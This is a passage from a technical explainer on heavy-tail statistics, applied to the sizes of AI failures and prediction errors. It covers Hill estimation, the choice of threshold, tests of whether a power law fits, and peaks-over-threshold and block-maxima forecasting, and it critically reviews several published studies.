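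A plateau at the wrong height is worse, because an analyst can't tell from the plot that it is wrong. In *Levy-stable distributions revisited*, Weron simulated samples from stable distributions, which are the only possible limits for rescaled sums of independent draws. Stable distributions with α below 2 have power-law tails and infinite variance. In a sample of 10,000 draws with a true α of 1.8, the Hill plot levelled off at about 2.85 between k = 200 and k = 400. By the usual formula, the 95% interval at k = 300 would run from about 2.6 to 3.2, so an analyst would confidently but wrongly report a finite variance. The estimate was close to 1.8 only for k below 50, where the plot is hardest to read.

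With a true α of 1.95, estimates ran from 4.4 to 4.6, and no choice of k gave the right value. The false plateau remained with a hundred times more data. For a million draws with α = 1.8, the plot of the top 10% levelled off at about the same wrong value, and only the largest 400 or so observations, under 0.04% of the sample, gave good estimates. Weron wrote the paper because economists had been using Hill estimates near 3 to rule out stable distributions for financial returns.

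The tail looks heavier than it is in the Hill horror case and lighter than it is in Weron's, so an analyst cannot correct for both errors by always adjusting the estimate in the same direction.

### Automatic choices of k

Choosing k by eye is unreliable, so statisticians have developed many rules for it. Some are designed to minimise the combined error directly. One of these, the double bootstrap, draws many random subsamples at two sizes smaller than the full sample, finds the best k at each size, and extrapolates to the full sample. Because the true ξ is unknown, the method tests each k using a property of exponential data. The average squared log excess should be twice the square of the average log excess, and if this relation fails badly, k reaches too far into the sample.

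Another family of methods chooses the threshold at which the fitted power law is closest to the data. The method of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, popular for network data, measures closeness by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. Belzile and Davison cite theoretical work showing that this method tends to set the threshold too high and gives a larger error than the Hill estimator with the best k.

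Németh and Zempléni (2018), in *Regression estimator for the tail index*, tested a related rule that compares quantiles. The average estimate was about 0.85 when the true ξ was 1 and about 1.6 when it was 2. These averages barely changed between samples of 500 and 10,000. The mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1, so when the true ξ is 1, a typical user of this rule would wrongly report a finite mean.

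Németh and Zempléni noticed that the shortfall was close to linear in ξ and proposed correcting it with a regression fitted to simulated data. For samples of 500, this worked well when ξ was between about 0.5 and 4. But for GPD data with a true ξ of 0.2, the corrected estimate averaged 0.44, so the correction is safe only if the analyst already knows that the tail is very heavy.

### Belzile and Davison's comparison

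Belzile and Davison's June 2026 review covers more than 40 threshold selection procedures and tests most of them on the same data, simulated from 16 distributions that range from light-tailed ones such as the gamma to power laws with ξ = 1. Earlier studies often attached an exact GPD tail to a different distribution at a sharp join. Belzile and Davison mostly avoid this because real tails seldom change abruptly and a sharp join makes the threshold too easy to find.

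They judge each procedure by how well it estimates the level that one observation in a thousand exceeds, mostly from samples of 2,000. They chose this target over ξ because users usually need a level or a probability, and a fit with the wrong ξ can still give a good answer at the level of interest. One group of 18 procedures fits a GPD by maximum likelihood, with candidate thresholds that leave 2% to 20% of the sample above them. Most of the 21 procedures in a second group combine the Hill estimator with Weissman's formula.

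No procedure performed best on every distribution. In the GPD group, many procedures chose the lowest available threshold. Two approaches did reasonably well throughout. TAILS chooses the threshold that gives the best match between fitted and observed quantiles, with extra weight on the largest values. The method by Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan scores thresholds by how well they predict left-out observations, and can average over thresholds instead of picking one.

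Belzile and Davison also calculated the error at an ideal threshold, which only someone who knew the true distribution could choose. The GPD procedures typically had 1.6 to 2 times the ideal error for exponential data, and about 3 to 5 times for a Cauchy distribution restricted to positive values, where ξ = 1. GPD estimates became noticeably worse once ξ reached 0.5. Belzile and Davison consider such values rare in applications, but AI harms would fall in this range if their variance is infinite.

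The Hill estimator showed the opposite pattern, doing badly when ξ was low and very well when tails were very heavy. Within the Hill group, Guillou and Hall's procedure, which tests whether the log excesses still look exponential, had the lowest bias. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov rule had the lowest mean squared error when ξ was below 0.25, and Bladt, Albrecher and Beirlant's method, which is based on trimmed Hill estimates, had the lowest when ξ was 0.5 or more. The best procedure therefore depends on ξ, the quantity it is supposed to help estimate.

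Two procedures that minimise an estimate of the combined error did consistently well on average but could "fail catastrophically for particular datasets". A sequential method gave sensible results in Drees's two simulated examples but returned no valid k in around 80% of cases here. Fixing ρ at a value such as −1 was more robust than estimating it, even though the fixed value was often wrong. Restricting k to a range such as 20 to 1,000 generally made the results less variable, but it biased estimates of ξ above 0.5.

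### Rainfall in Padova

Belzile and Davison then applied the procedures to daily rainfall in Padova, Italy, from July to September of 1878 to 2016. The data contain 3,311 daily totals above 2 millimetres. They wanted to estimate the 100-year return level, the daily total that a summer's maximum has a 1% chance of exceeding.

| | GPD procedures | Hill procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedances used | 34 to 663 | 1 to 548 |
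| Estimate of ξ | 0.07 to 0.24 | 0.20 to 0.51 |
| 100-year return level | 108 to 125 mm | 107 to 348 mm |

The Hill column leaves out two procedures that use a different estimator of ξ. The GPD procedures used from 1% to 20% of the data and agreed on the return level to within about 15%, while the Hill procedures' return levels differed by a factor of more than three. As the Hill procedures used more observations, their estimates of ξ tended to rise, and Weissman's formula magnified the increase. The GPD has a free scale parameter, σ, so changes in ξ and σ could compensate for each other.

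Disagreement over k can be even wider. For 2,167 Danish fire insurance losses, a standard test case, the Hill procedures gave values of k from 17 to 1,796. A Hill estimate at a single k therefore gives little information about a set of AI failures. A reader needs to see the estimate over a wide range of k, and the forecast that each value implies, before relying on the result.

### Dependent and unequal data

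The standard error ξ/√k assumes independent observations. If large failures come in clusters of four near-copies, the true standard error is about twice the calculated one. Drees found in simulations that when data are dependent, confidence intervals for extreme levels that assume independence can contain the true value much less often than they should. Belzile and Davison simulated series in which each value was correlated with the one before, and found that procedures that ignored this dependence systematically overestimated high levels for heavy-tailed distributions.

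Pooling data from different sources changes what the analyst is estimating. In *Extreme value inference for heterogeneous heavy-tailed data*, Daouia, Hachem and Stupfler (2026) study independent observations that each have their own distribution. If the average of those distributions has a power-law tail, the Hill estimator still works, but it estimates the ξ of the average. A pooled estimate for ten chatbots therefore describes a failure drawn at random from the pool, and may not describe any individual chatbot.

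Daouia and colleagues show that pooling data from different distributions can give the estimate a smaller variance than it would have with identically distributed data. This happens only if some observations have a substantial chance of exceeding even a very high threshold, which makes the number of exceedances less random. If every observation has only a small chance of exceeding the threshold, the usual standard error is approximately right.

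### The estimate is always positive

Each of the k largest values is at least as large as the (k + 1)th largest, so no log ratio can be negative. The Hill estimate is therefore above zero unless all k + 1 values are tied, even for data from a distribution with an upper limit. The table shows the value the estimate centres on in very large samples, for different fractions of the distribution used.

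| Distribution | True ξ | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 1 | −1 | 0.054 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Lognormal, log-scale standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

A Hill estimate alone therefore cannot show that a tail is not a power law. An analyst who takes the top 1% of 10,000 lognormal losses will get a Hill estimate of about 0.34, with a standard error of 0.03, and may report a power law with α near 3 and an infinite third moment, even though the lognormal tail is not a power law and all its moments are finite. Pareto losses with α = 3 give nearly the same estimate and standard error.

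The only sign in the table that the lognormal data do not follow a power law is that their estimates fall as the threshold rises. The estimate drops by 0.06 between the top 1% and the top 0.1%. In a sample of 10,000, the top 0.1% is ten observations, and the estimate from them would have a standard error of about 0.09, so the analyst could not tell the drop from noise. The Hill estimator assumes a power law, and checking that assumption takes a separate test.

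## Testing whether a power law fits at all

The Hill estimator returns a positive ξ for almost any data, so an analyst who claims a power law needs separate evidence that the tail has that shape. Since Pareto's work on wealth in the 1890s, the usual evidence has been a plot. If S(x) = C · x^(−α), then

log S(x) = log C − α · log x

so a power law forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

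Tails that don't follow a power law can look just as straight over the range a sample covers. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values above a lower limit of 15 from each of a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three plots looked roughly straight. The usual measure of a line's fit, r², is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and in practice it is rarely low, whatever the distribution. A straight plot is therefore only weak evidence for a power law, though a clearly bent one is evidence against it.

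### The slope of the line is a poor estimate

Many researchers also fit the line by least squares and take its slope as the exponent. Clauset and colleagues tested this on 10,000 draws from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, which is a tail index of 1.5.

| Method | Density exponent | Tail index |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| Least squares, histogram with equal bins | 1.39 | 0.39 |
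| Least squares, histogram with widening bins | 1.19 | 0.19 |
| Least squares, cumulative plot with equal bins | 2.48 | 1.48 |
| Least squares, cumulative plot without bins | 2.49 | 1.49 |
| Maximum likelihood | 2.50 | 1.50 |

Both histogram fits imply an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite. In a similar test on whole numbers, least squares gave estimates from 1.5 to 2.57.

The histogram fails because most bins far out in the tail hold one observation or none. Zero has no logarithm, so the empty bins drop out of the fit, and the bins with one observation keep the end of the fitted line too high. The cumulative plot avoids this, but its neighbouring points share most of their data, which makes the reported standard error far too small. For the fit without bins, the reported error was 0.0003 and the actual error was 0.013. The estimate of 1.19 had a reported standard error of 0.02,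 so the analyst could not have seen from the output that it was wrong.

Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, had already found the same bias by repeating such an experiment 50 times. Fitting a line to the whole histogram gave an average exponent of 1.59 instead of the true 2.50. Fitting a line to only the first five points gave the right exponent on average, but the estimates varied more than twice as much as maximum likelihood estimates.

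These differences can change whether the fitted power law has a finite variance. For a network of interacting yeast proteins, an earlier paper reported a density exponent of 2.44, which implies an infinite variance. Clauset and colleagues estimated 3.1 ± 0.3, and the central value of 3.1 implies a finite variance.

### The recipe of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

In their alternative, the analyst first chooses the cut-off, the threshold above which the power law is supposed to hold. For each candidate cut-off, the analyst fits the exponent by maximum likelihood, which for continuous data is equivalent to the Hill estimator. The analyst then computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D, the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions, and keeps the cut-off with the smallest D.

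The five losses used earlier to illustrate the Hill estimator (100, 50, 30, 20 and 15, with a threshold of 10) gave a fitted tail index of 0.82. All five exceed a level just below 15, but the fitted curve puts only 72% of losses above that level. This is the largest gap between the data and the curve, so D = 0.28.

This step returns a cut-off and an exponent for any data, so the next step checks the fit by simulation:

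1. Create an artificial data set of the same size. Draw the values above the cut-off from the fitted power law, and resample those below it from the real data.
2. Choose a new cut-off and exponent for the artificial data, exactly as for the real data, and record D.
3. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real one.

About 2,500 repetitions give a p-value accurate to within 0.01. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less. A small p-value counts against the power law here because the power law is the hypothesis under test, whereas in most research a small p-value supports the author's claim.

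Refitting each artificial data set is essential because a fitted curve lies closer to the data than the true curve does, and standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov tables don't correct for this. For 1,000 observations, the standard 5% limit for D is about 0.043. Goldstein and colleagues simulated power laws with fitted exponents and found that the limit should be 0.022. An analyst who uses the standard table will therefore accept many poor fits.

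A large p-value shows only that the test found no clear conflict with a power law. With 100 observations or fewer, the lognormal and exponential samples described above also passed the test on average.

The last step compares the power law with rival distributions, each fitted to the same data above the cut-off. The log likelihood ratio is

R = Σ [log p₁(xᵢ) − log p₂(xᵢ)]

where p₁ is the fitted density of the power law and p₂ that of the rival. A positive R favours the power law. If the individual differences have standard deviation s, chance alone moves R by about s√n, so a value of R that is small compared with s√n leaves the question open. In simulations, Clauset and colleagues often picked the wrong distribution when they relied on the sign of R alone. When they also required the result to be statistically significant, errors fell to a few in a thousand.

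The likelihood ratio can show which of two distributions fits better, but both may fit badly. It also needs a different significance test when one family contains the other. For example, a power law with an exponential cut-off includes the pure power law as a special case, so it can never fit worse than the pure power law.

### How 24 supposed power laws fared

Clauset and colleagues applied the recipe to 24 data sets that people had described as power laws. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test for 17 and failed it for 7. After comparing it with other distributions, they rated the support for the power law as follows.

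| Support for a power law | Data sets | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | Word frequencies in *Moby Dick* |
| Moderate, with plausible rivals | 10 | War deaths, terrorist attacks, blackouts, city populations |
| Only with an exponential cut-off | 10 | Earthquakes, forest fires, solar flares |
| None | 3 | Web file sizes, personal wealth, a metabolic network |

The comparisons with the lognormal are the most relevant to claims about infinite moments. At the 0.1 level, the test favored the lognormal for five data sets, the power law for one, and neither for 18. The one that favored the power law was web file sizes, for which the goodness-of-fit test had already rejected it. The test could not separate the two distributions even for word frequencies (p = 0.69), so the "good" rating for that data set depends on the power law fitting better than the other alternatives. The results were also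 undecided for deaths in wars and terrorist attacks and for customers affected by blackouts, which are the closest of these data to records of AI harm.

### How a lognormal imitates a power law

Suppose the median failure has severity 1 and the logarithm of severity is normally distributed with standard deviation 2, the value Clauset and colleagues used for their simulated lognormal. The table gives the local slope of the log-log plot with its sign reversed, which an analyst would read as α.

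| Share of failures above the level | Level | Apparent α |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 105 | 1.3 |
| 0.1% | 483 | 1.7 |
| One in a million | 13,451 | 2.5 |
| One in a billion | 162,000 | 3.1 |

The distribution has a mean of 7.4 and a standard deviation of 54, and every higher moment is finite. But the slope stays below 2 until only about one failure in 12,000 is larger, so an analyst with 10,000 failures would see a tail that seems to have infinite variance. The Hill estimate from the top 5% would be about 0.84, or α = 1.2.

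The mistake matters most when the analyst extrapolates. A power law fitted to the top 5% puts the one-in-a-million failure at about 227,000, 17 times the true level.

In *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited*, Corral and González (2018) describe a simple test of a power law against a lognormal. The log excesses of a power law are exponential, so the ratio of their standard deviation to their mean is 1, while for a lognormal it is smaller. The analyst simulates exponential samples of the same size as the observed one and rejects the power law in favour of the lognormal if the observed ratio is below the 5th percentile of the simulated ratios. No unbiased test is better at separating these two distributions.

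Even so, the test needs a lot of data. For the top 5% of any lognormal, the ratio centres on 0.89. With k exceedances, the chance variation in the ratio is about 1/√k, so the analyst needs roughly 200 exceedances for an even chance of rejecting the power law. For the top 0.1%, the ratio centres on 0.94 and the analyst needs over 700 exceedances, from a sample of more than 700,000.

Ruling out a lognormal in favour of a power law is harder still. Above a cut-off, a lognormal with a very large spread becomes indistinguishable from a power law, so no finite sample can rule out every lognormal. The lognormal also has an extra parameter and can match a power law as closely as needed. This explains why R favoured the lognormal in 21 of the 24 data sets, and it makes that result weak evidence against power laws.

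### Other common mistakes

Counts, such as the number of people an incident affects, need a formula for whole numbers. Clauset and colleagues applied the continuous formula to 10,000 whole numbers drawn from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5 and a cut-off of 1, and got an estimate of 4.46. About three quarters of such numbers equal 1 and contribute a log ratio of zero, which makes the tail look much lighter than it is. Subtracting one half from the cut-off in the formula reduces the error to about 1% once the cut-off is 6 or more. Without this correction, the cut-off has to be about 100 to reach the same accuracy.

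Data recorded in ranges need a modified version of the procedure, which *Power-law distributions in binned empirical data* (2012) provides. In *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law*, Corral, Serra and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2019) simulated whole-number data that follow power laws. They found that fitting size against rank was inadequate, while fitting the distribution of sizes recovered the exponents with at most some bias.

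Choosing the cut-off by eye, where the plot starts to look straight, makes the p-value too favourable to the power law because the simulation cannot repeat that choice. A very high cut-off also makes a false power law more likely to pass, because few observations remain to test it. Even an automatic choice can be very uncertain. For terrorist attacks, the recipe put 547 events above the cut-off, with an uncertainty of 1,663.

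The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is also least sensitive in the far tail, according to the documentation for the software package *Powerlaw* (2013). If the five largest of 1,000 exceedances were ten times larger, the observed curve would move by at most 0.005, well within the limit of 0.022. The test could easily miss this change, even though those five values might account for most of the total harm. Clauset and colleagues tried the Anderson–Darling distance, which gives the tail more weight, but it set cut-offs at least ten times too high.

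Truncation bends the end of a tail downwards. A company cannot harm more users than it has, and an insurance record may stop at the policy limit. A power law can describe the middle of such data well, but the exponent fitted there does not determine which moments exist. The exponent can also change partway along the tail. For earthquakes worldwide above magnitude 7.5, Corral and González estimate a density exponent of about 2.1, compared with the usual value of about 1.67. The mean of the energy-like measure they use is infinite under the usual exponent but finite under the higher one.

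A mixture of distributions can produce a nearly straight line on a log-log plot even if none of them is a power law. Suppose a system has four kinds of failure, each with exponentially distributed severity. Their mean severities are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and they make up 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1% of failures. Then 12.1% of all failures exceed a severity of 3, 1.21% exceed 30, and 0.12% exceed 300. Over this range, each tenfold increase in severity divides the share by about ten, as in a power law with α = 1, which has an infinite mean. But only 0.005% of failures exceed 3,000, less than half of what the power law predicts, and the mixture's true mean is 3.7.

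### Criticism of the recipe

Corral and González object that nobody had justified choosing the cut-off that gives the smallest D, that the recipe does not cover truncated power laws, and that it rejected simulated data with true power-law tails. Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2012) make the same objection about simulated data in *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions*. With a pass mark of 0.1, the test should reject about one true power law in ten, so these rejections are a flaw only if they are more frequent than that.

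Bhattacharya, Chen and colleagues (2020) partly answered the first objection in *Consistency of the PLFit estimator for power-law data*. They proved that the estimated exponent converges to the true one as the sample grows, for any continuous distribution with a power-law tail. The proof does not cover whole-number data, and convergence alone does not guarantee an accurate estimate from a sample of a few hundred.

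The results are less reassuring for samples of realistic size. In *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis*, Drees, Janßen and colleagues (2018) simulated exact power laws, for which using every observation is best. The minimum distance rule discarded more than a quarter of the data about 25% of the time and more than half about 8% of the time. The typical error was 37% larger than necessary, and nominal 95% intervals missed the true exponent more than 8% of the time.

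Corral and González propose testing every possible range of the data and keeping the widest one in which the power-law fit has a p-value above 0.20. The physicist Albert-László Barabási accepts any p-value above 0.01, according to *Deterministic scale-invariant dynamics in a logistic Game-of-Life model* (2024). The power-law fit to the forest fire data in the original study had p = 0.05, so it fails at a threshold of 0.1 and passes at 0.01.

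A more serious problem is that the recipe assumes independent observations. Gerlach and Altmann (2019), in *Testing statistical laws in complex systems*, simulated correlated data that followed a power law exactly. At a 5% significance level, the recipe should have rejected 5% of the data sets, but it rejected nearly all of the large ones. Correlated data contain less information than the same number of independent draws, so they deviate further from the fitted curve.

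Gerlach and Altmann recommend shuffling the data and testing random subsamples of different sizes. The analyst relies on the result for one subsample size, which is the full sample size divided by the estimated distance at which two observations become independent. In their simulation, 100,000 correlated values were equivalent to about 245 independent ones, and the rejection rate returned to 5% for subsamples of that size.

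They also examined 59,555 earthquakes in Southern California. A test on the full catalogue rejects the standard law for earthquake sizes, which is equivalent to a power law in energy. But they conservatively estimate that only one observation in 791 is independent, which leaves about 75, and tests on subsamples begin to reject the law only at around 1,000 observations. The data therefore don't justify rejecting the law, but they do little to confirm it, because 75 observations would seldom rule out a lognormal either. Incident reports that arrive in bursts after a news story have the same problem.

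The longest dispute is about networks, where researchers had often claimed that the number of links per node follows a power law. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2018) applied the recipe to 927 network data sets. The lognormal fitted better in 45% of them, the power law fitted better in 12%, and the comparison was undecided in the rest. Only 4% of the data sets met their strictest standard.

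Part of that scarcity comes from the definition. The two strongest categories required a density exponent between 2 and 3, and about 11% of the data sets reached the weaker of the two. When Broido and Clauset removed the limits on the exponent and stopped counting an exponential cut-off against the power law, the share rose to 23%, almost entirely because of the first change.

*Scale-free Networks Well Done* argues that the recipe tests for a pure power law, which real processes seldom produce, instead of a tail that approaches one. No test on finite data can settle whether a tail approaches a power law. For example, a power law with a density exponent of 2 and an exponential cut-off at 500 looks pure until the sample has well over 500 observations. Conversely, if a distribution is uniform except for a power-law tail that holds one observation in 5,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain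 no observations from the tail.

The paper instead counts a network as power-law if three estimators all give ξ above 0.25, and 49% of the undirected networks qualify. This standard seems too lenient for claims about moments. For the top 5% of the lognormal in the table above, estimates of ξ centre on 0.84 with the Hill estimator and 0.70 with the moments estimator, which is also one of the three. Both stay near 0.5 even for the top 0.1%.

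*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) instead checks whether networks and smaller samples from them follow the same curve after rescaling. This test uses information about how the tail changes with system size, which a single list of failures does not contain.

### A checklist for published power-law claims

- Check whether the exponent belongs to the survival function or the density.
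- Count the observations above the cut-off. Clauset and colleagues advise caution below about 50, and separating a power law from a lognormal usually takes hundreds.
- Find out how the authors chose the cut-off, and whether the estimate changes much when it moves.
- Look for maximum likelihood in the form that suits the data: continuous values, whole numbers or ranges. Disregard an exponent from a line through a histogram.
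- Look for a p-value from simulations that refitted both the cut-off and the exponent. A pass from a small sample is very weak support.
- See whether the authors compared the power law with a lognormal and with a truncated power law, and whether the result was significant. If it was undecided, the data do not support a claim of infinite mean or variance.
- Ask whether the observations are independent, and whether they mix different kinds of failure.
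- For any forecast beyond the largest observation, ask for the same forecast from a fitted lognormal. If the two differ by a factor of ten, the choice of distribution accounts for most of the answer.

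## Fitting the largest errors and estimating a worst case

An analyst can forecast large failures without first establishing that their sizes follow a power law, because the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) also covers exponential and bounded tails. The standard way to fit it is called peaks over threshold.

### Peaks over threshold in five steps

1. Choose a threshold u and subtract it from every observation above it. This leaves k excesses, y₁ to yₖ. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20, whatever the size of the full sample.
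2. Find the σ and ξ that maximise the log likelihood, −k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) · Σ log(1 + ξyᵢ/σ).
3. Repeat the fit at higher thresholds. If the GPD holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold v, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u).
4. Extrapolate with S(x) ≈ (k/n) · [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).
5. Report an interval for the forecast itself, because people will act on the forecast rather than on ξ.

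When ξ is negative, the distribution fitted in the second step has an upper limit, which must lie above every observation. As that limit approaches the largest observation, the likelihood can rise to infinity, so the software must search for a local maximum instead. The usual standard errors are valid only for ξ above −0.5. If the scores are heavily rounded, the analyst should enter each one as a range, such as 6.5 to 7.5 for a recorded 7.

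### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 10,000 predictions on a test set, 200 errors exceed u = 5, and the fit gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0.2. The chance that a new prediction has an error above 15 is then

S(15) ≈ 0.02 · (1 + 0.2 · 10)^(−5) = 0.02/243

or about 8 in 100,000. The test set had a little better than an even chance of containing such an error, so this forecast lies near the edge of the data. For the level that one prediction in a million exceeds, the same fit gives about 36, which is well beyond it.

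The standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.085 here, so the 95% range for ξ is about 0.03 to 0.37. With σ fixed at 1, the chance of an error above 15 rises from about 3 in a million at the bottom of this range to 3 in 10,000 at the top, a factor of almost 100.

However, holding σ fixed exaggerates the uncertainty, because fitting the same 200 excesses with a lower ξ requires a higher σ. By the standard large-sample formulas, the best-fitting σ is about 1.14 when ξ is 0.03 and about 0.86 when ξ is 0.37.

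| ξ | σ | Errors above 15, per million predictions | Level that one in a million exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1 | 3 | 17 |
| 0.03 | 1.14 | 8 | 18 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 82 | 36 |
| 0.37 | 0.86 | 220 | 93 |
| 0.37 | 1 | 305 | 108 |

When σ adjusts, the factor falls from almost 100 to about 26. That is still a wide range for a developer who expects a million users, even though the sample has 200 exceedances, more than many studies of failures have.

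The range is also lopsided. The standard interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, would run from about −4 to 20 in 100,000, but a probability can't be negative. Belzile and Davison note that estimates of tail probabilities and high levels usually have quite skewed distributions. The common remedy is a profile likelihood interval. To compute it, the analyst rewrites the GPD so that the forecast is one of its two parameters, finds the best fit for each possible value of the forecast, and keeps the values whose log likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum.

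### What the stability check can detect

In the example, the fitted tail has about 80 errors above 6 and 37 above 7. Refitting at those thresholds should give about the same ξ, with σ near 1.2 and 1.4. But the standard error of ξ grows from 0.08 at the original threshold to 0.13 at 6 and 0.20 at 7, so only a large change in ξ would be distinguishable from sampling error.

A simpler version of the check uses the average excess, which changes linearly with the threshold for a GPD with ξ below 1. Here it should rise from 1.25 at a threshold of 5 to 1.5 at 6 and 1.75 at 7. The line is flat for an exponential tail and slopes downwards for a bounded tail.

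As with Hill plots, stable estimates are weak evidence because neighbouring fits share most of their data. They also don't show that the GPD fits. Belzile and Davison therefore advise also checking the fit in the upper tail, for example with a quantile plot, which plots each observed value against the value the fitted distribution predicts for its rank. They also tried to automate the stability check by choosing the lowest threshold whose interval for ξ contains the estimates from all higher thresholds. This usually selected very low thresholds because the intervals were too wide to reveal disagreement between the estimates.

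Some newer models add a third parameter so the distribution can change gradually into a GPD, which allows a lower threshold. The extra parameter is hard to estimate separately from σ and ξ, and Belzile and Davison doubt that the gain is worth the added uncertainty.

### Block maxima

The older method fits the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV) to the largest value in each block of data. If the same 10,000 errors are split into 100 blocks of 100, each block has two errors above 5 on average. The chance that a block's maximum exceeds 15 is then 1 − exp(−2/243), or 0.8%. This is about 100 times the chance for a single prediction, because each block contains 100 predictions. A GEV fit gives probabilities for whole blocks, so the analyst must convert them to get the probability for a single prediction.

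Block maxima discard some large values, but *A horse racing between the block maxima method and the peak-over-threshold approach* (Bücher and Zhou, 2018) compares the two methods mathematically and finds that neither is better in general. For exponential data, the error in ξ shrinks like n^(−1/2) with peaks over threshold and n^(−1/3) with block maxima, so halving it takes four times as much data with the first method and eight times with the second. For Fréchet data the rates are reversed, because each observation already follows a GEV. Where the rates are equal, block maxima typically have a smaller variance but a larger bias.

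When large errors come in clusters, Bücher and Zhou prefer peaks over threshold for estimating how often a randomly chosen query causes an error above 15. The method remains valid under clustering but becomes less precise. They prefer block maxima for estimating the worst error in a typical week, because weekly maxima already reflect the clustering, while peaks over threshold needs a separate estimate of how strongly the large values cluster.

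### Why normal errors look bounded

Many prediction errors are roughly normal. The extremes of normal data converge slowly to their limiting distribution, so both methods give a negative ξ at any realistic sample size, although the true ξ is 0.

A normal variable that exceeds the level of the top 10% does so by 0.47 standard deviations on average. This average excess falls to 0.34 for the top 1% and 0.20 for the top millionth. For an exponential tail, it would stay constant. A GPD can match a shrinking average excess only if ξ is negative, and the shrinkage slows so gradually that ξ stays clearly below 0.

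Belzile and Davison fitted the GPD to ten million simulated normal exceedances at each of three thresholds. The estimates of ξ were −0.123 for the top 10%, −0.117 for the top 5% and −0.088 for the top 1%. Almost none of the gap from zero is random error, so more data would not help much.

A GPD with the wrong ξ can forecast better than one with the correct ξ, but only over a limited range. For example, we can fit the top 10% of a normal distribution with either an exponential tail, which has the correct ξ of 0, or a GPD with ξ = −0.123, choosing σ in each case to match the average excess. The true chance of exceeding four standard deviations is 3.2 in 100,000. The GPD gives about the same number, while the exponential gives 32 in 100,000. At five standard deviations both are badly wrong, with the GPD more than ten times too low and the exponential more than 100 times too high. The GPD also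 implies an upper limit between five and six standard deviations, although a normal distribution has none.

Fisher and Tippett showed numerically in 1928 that maxima of normal data are closer to a bounded distribution than to the Gumbel limit, according to *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications)* (2024). Statisticians call the better-fitting distribution a penultimate approximation. *Penultimate Analysis of the Conditional Multivariate Extremes Tail Model* (2019) reports that letting ξ depend on the sample size reduces the error from order 1/log n to order 1/(log n)². Squaring the sample size then quarters the error instead of halving it. *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes* (Lei, Ma and Tian, 2025) shows that the rate also depends on how one rescales the maximum.

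A negative estimate of ξ is therefore weak evidence that a model's errors have a limit. It supports forecasts of errors somewhat larger than those observed, but it does not guarantee that errors will stay below the implied limit.

### A test on regression errors

Michelucci and Venturini (2025) applied both methods to ordinary regression models in *New Statistical Framework for Extreme Error Probability in High-Stakes Domains*. They repeatedly drew a training set and a validation set, trained the model from scratch, and recorded either the largest validation error or all those above a threshold. They then fitted a GEV to the maxima and a GPD to the errors above the threshold.

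The synthetic data followed the curve y = x² with uniform noise between −5 and 5, and each of the 10,000 repetitions used 50 new validation cases. The two real data sets covered diabetes progression in 442 patients and life expectancy in 193 countries (1,853 complete records). For these, each repetition trained on a random 80% of the cases and validated on the other 20%. The table gives the results for linear regression.

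| | Synthetic curve | Diabetes | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error | 7.0 | 44.9 | 2.8 years |
| Threshold for the GPD | 15 | 165 | 10 years |
| ξ from the maxima | −0.33 | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Reported 95% level | 27.4 | 177.2 | 25.6 years |

The largest errors were several times the average error, so the average alone would mislead a doctor who relied on a single prediction. The other results should be interpreted more cautiously.

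The GEV describes the largest of 50 errors, so 27.4 is the level that this largest error stays below in 95% of cases. Michelucci and Venturini interpret it as the 95% level for any single linear regression error. If the fit is right, a single error stays below 27.4 about 99.9% of the time. Their GPD result applies only to predictions whose error already exceeds 15. Of these, 79% have an error below 19, but Michelucci and Venturini report this as 79% of all predictions.

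The published 95% level for life expectancy, 25.6 years, is impossible under the published fit. The parameters μ = 18.217, ψ = 1.559 and ξ = −0.296 give an upper limit of 23.5 years and a 95% level of 21.3 years. Entering ξ as +0.296 gives 25.6 years, so the cause is probably a reversed sign. SciPy, a widely used Python library, defines the GEV's shape parameter as −ξ.

A deeper problem is that the real data sets contain few independent extremes. Each repetition puts a random fifth of the cases into validation, so the hardest case to predict has a 20% chance of being included, and when it is, it usually provides the maximum. The second-hardest provides it in about 16% of repetitions, and the ten hardest together in about 89%. The maxima from thousands of repetitions therefore come mostly from the same ten or so patients. The published 95% interval for ξ in the diabetes data, −0.330 to −0.320,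 is narrower than ten patients can support because it mainly reflects how many times the data were split.

Michelucci and Venturini judged the fit from plots of the same maxima they had used to estimate the parameters, and did not check the extrapolation on held-out extremes. A real test would set some cases aside before fitting, forecast how many of their errors exceed a high level, and compare that forecast with the actual count. They do acknowledge that small data sets make the estimates less reliable and that the error distribution may change over time.

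The synthetic data allow a partial check because their true limits can be calculated. An unrestricted decision tree memorises its training data, including the noise, so its error on a new case is close to the difference between two noise terms, which cannot exceed 10. Fitting the maxima of the tree's validation errors gave μ = 9.691, ψ = 0.160 and ξ = −0.521, which implies an upper limit of 10.0. The chance that the difference between two such noise terms comes within δ of its limit falls like δ², which implies ξ = −0.5, close to the fitted value. The method can recover a true limit when every maximum comes from new data and the sample includes values close to the limit.

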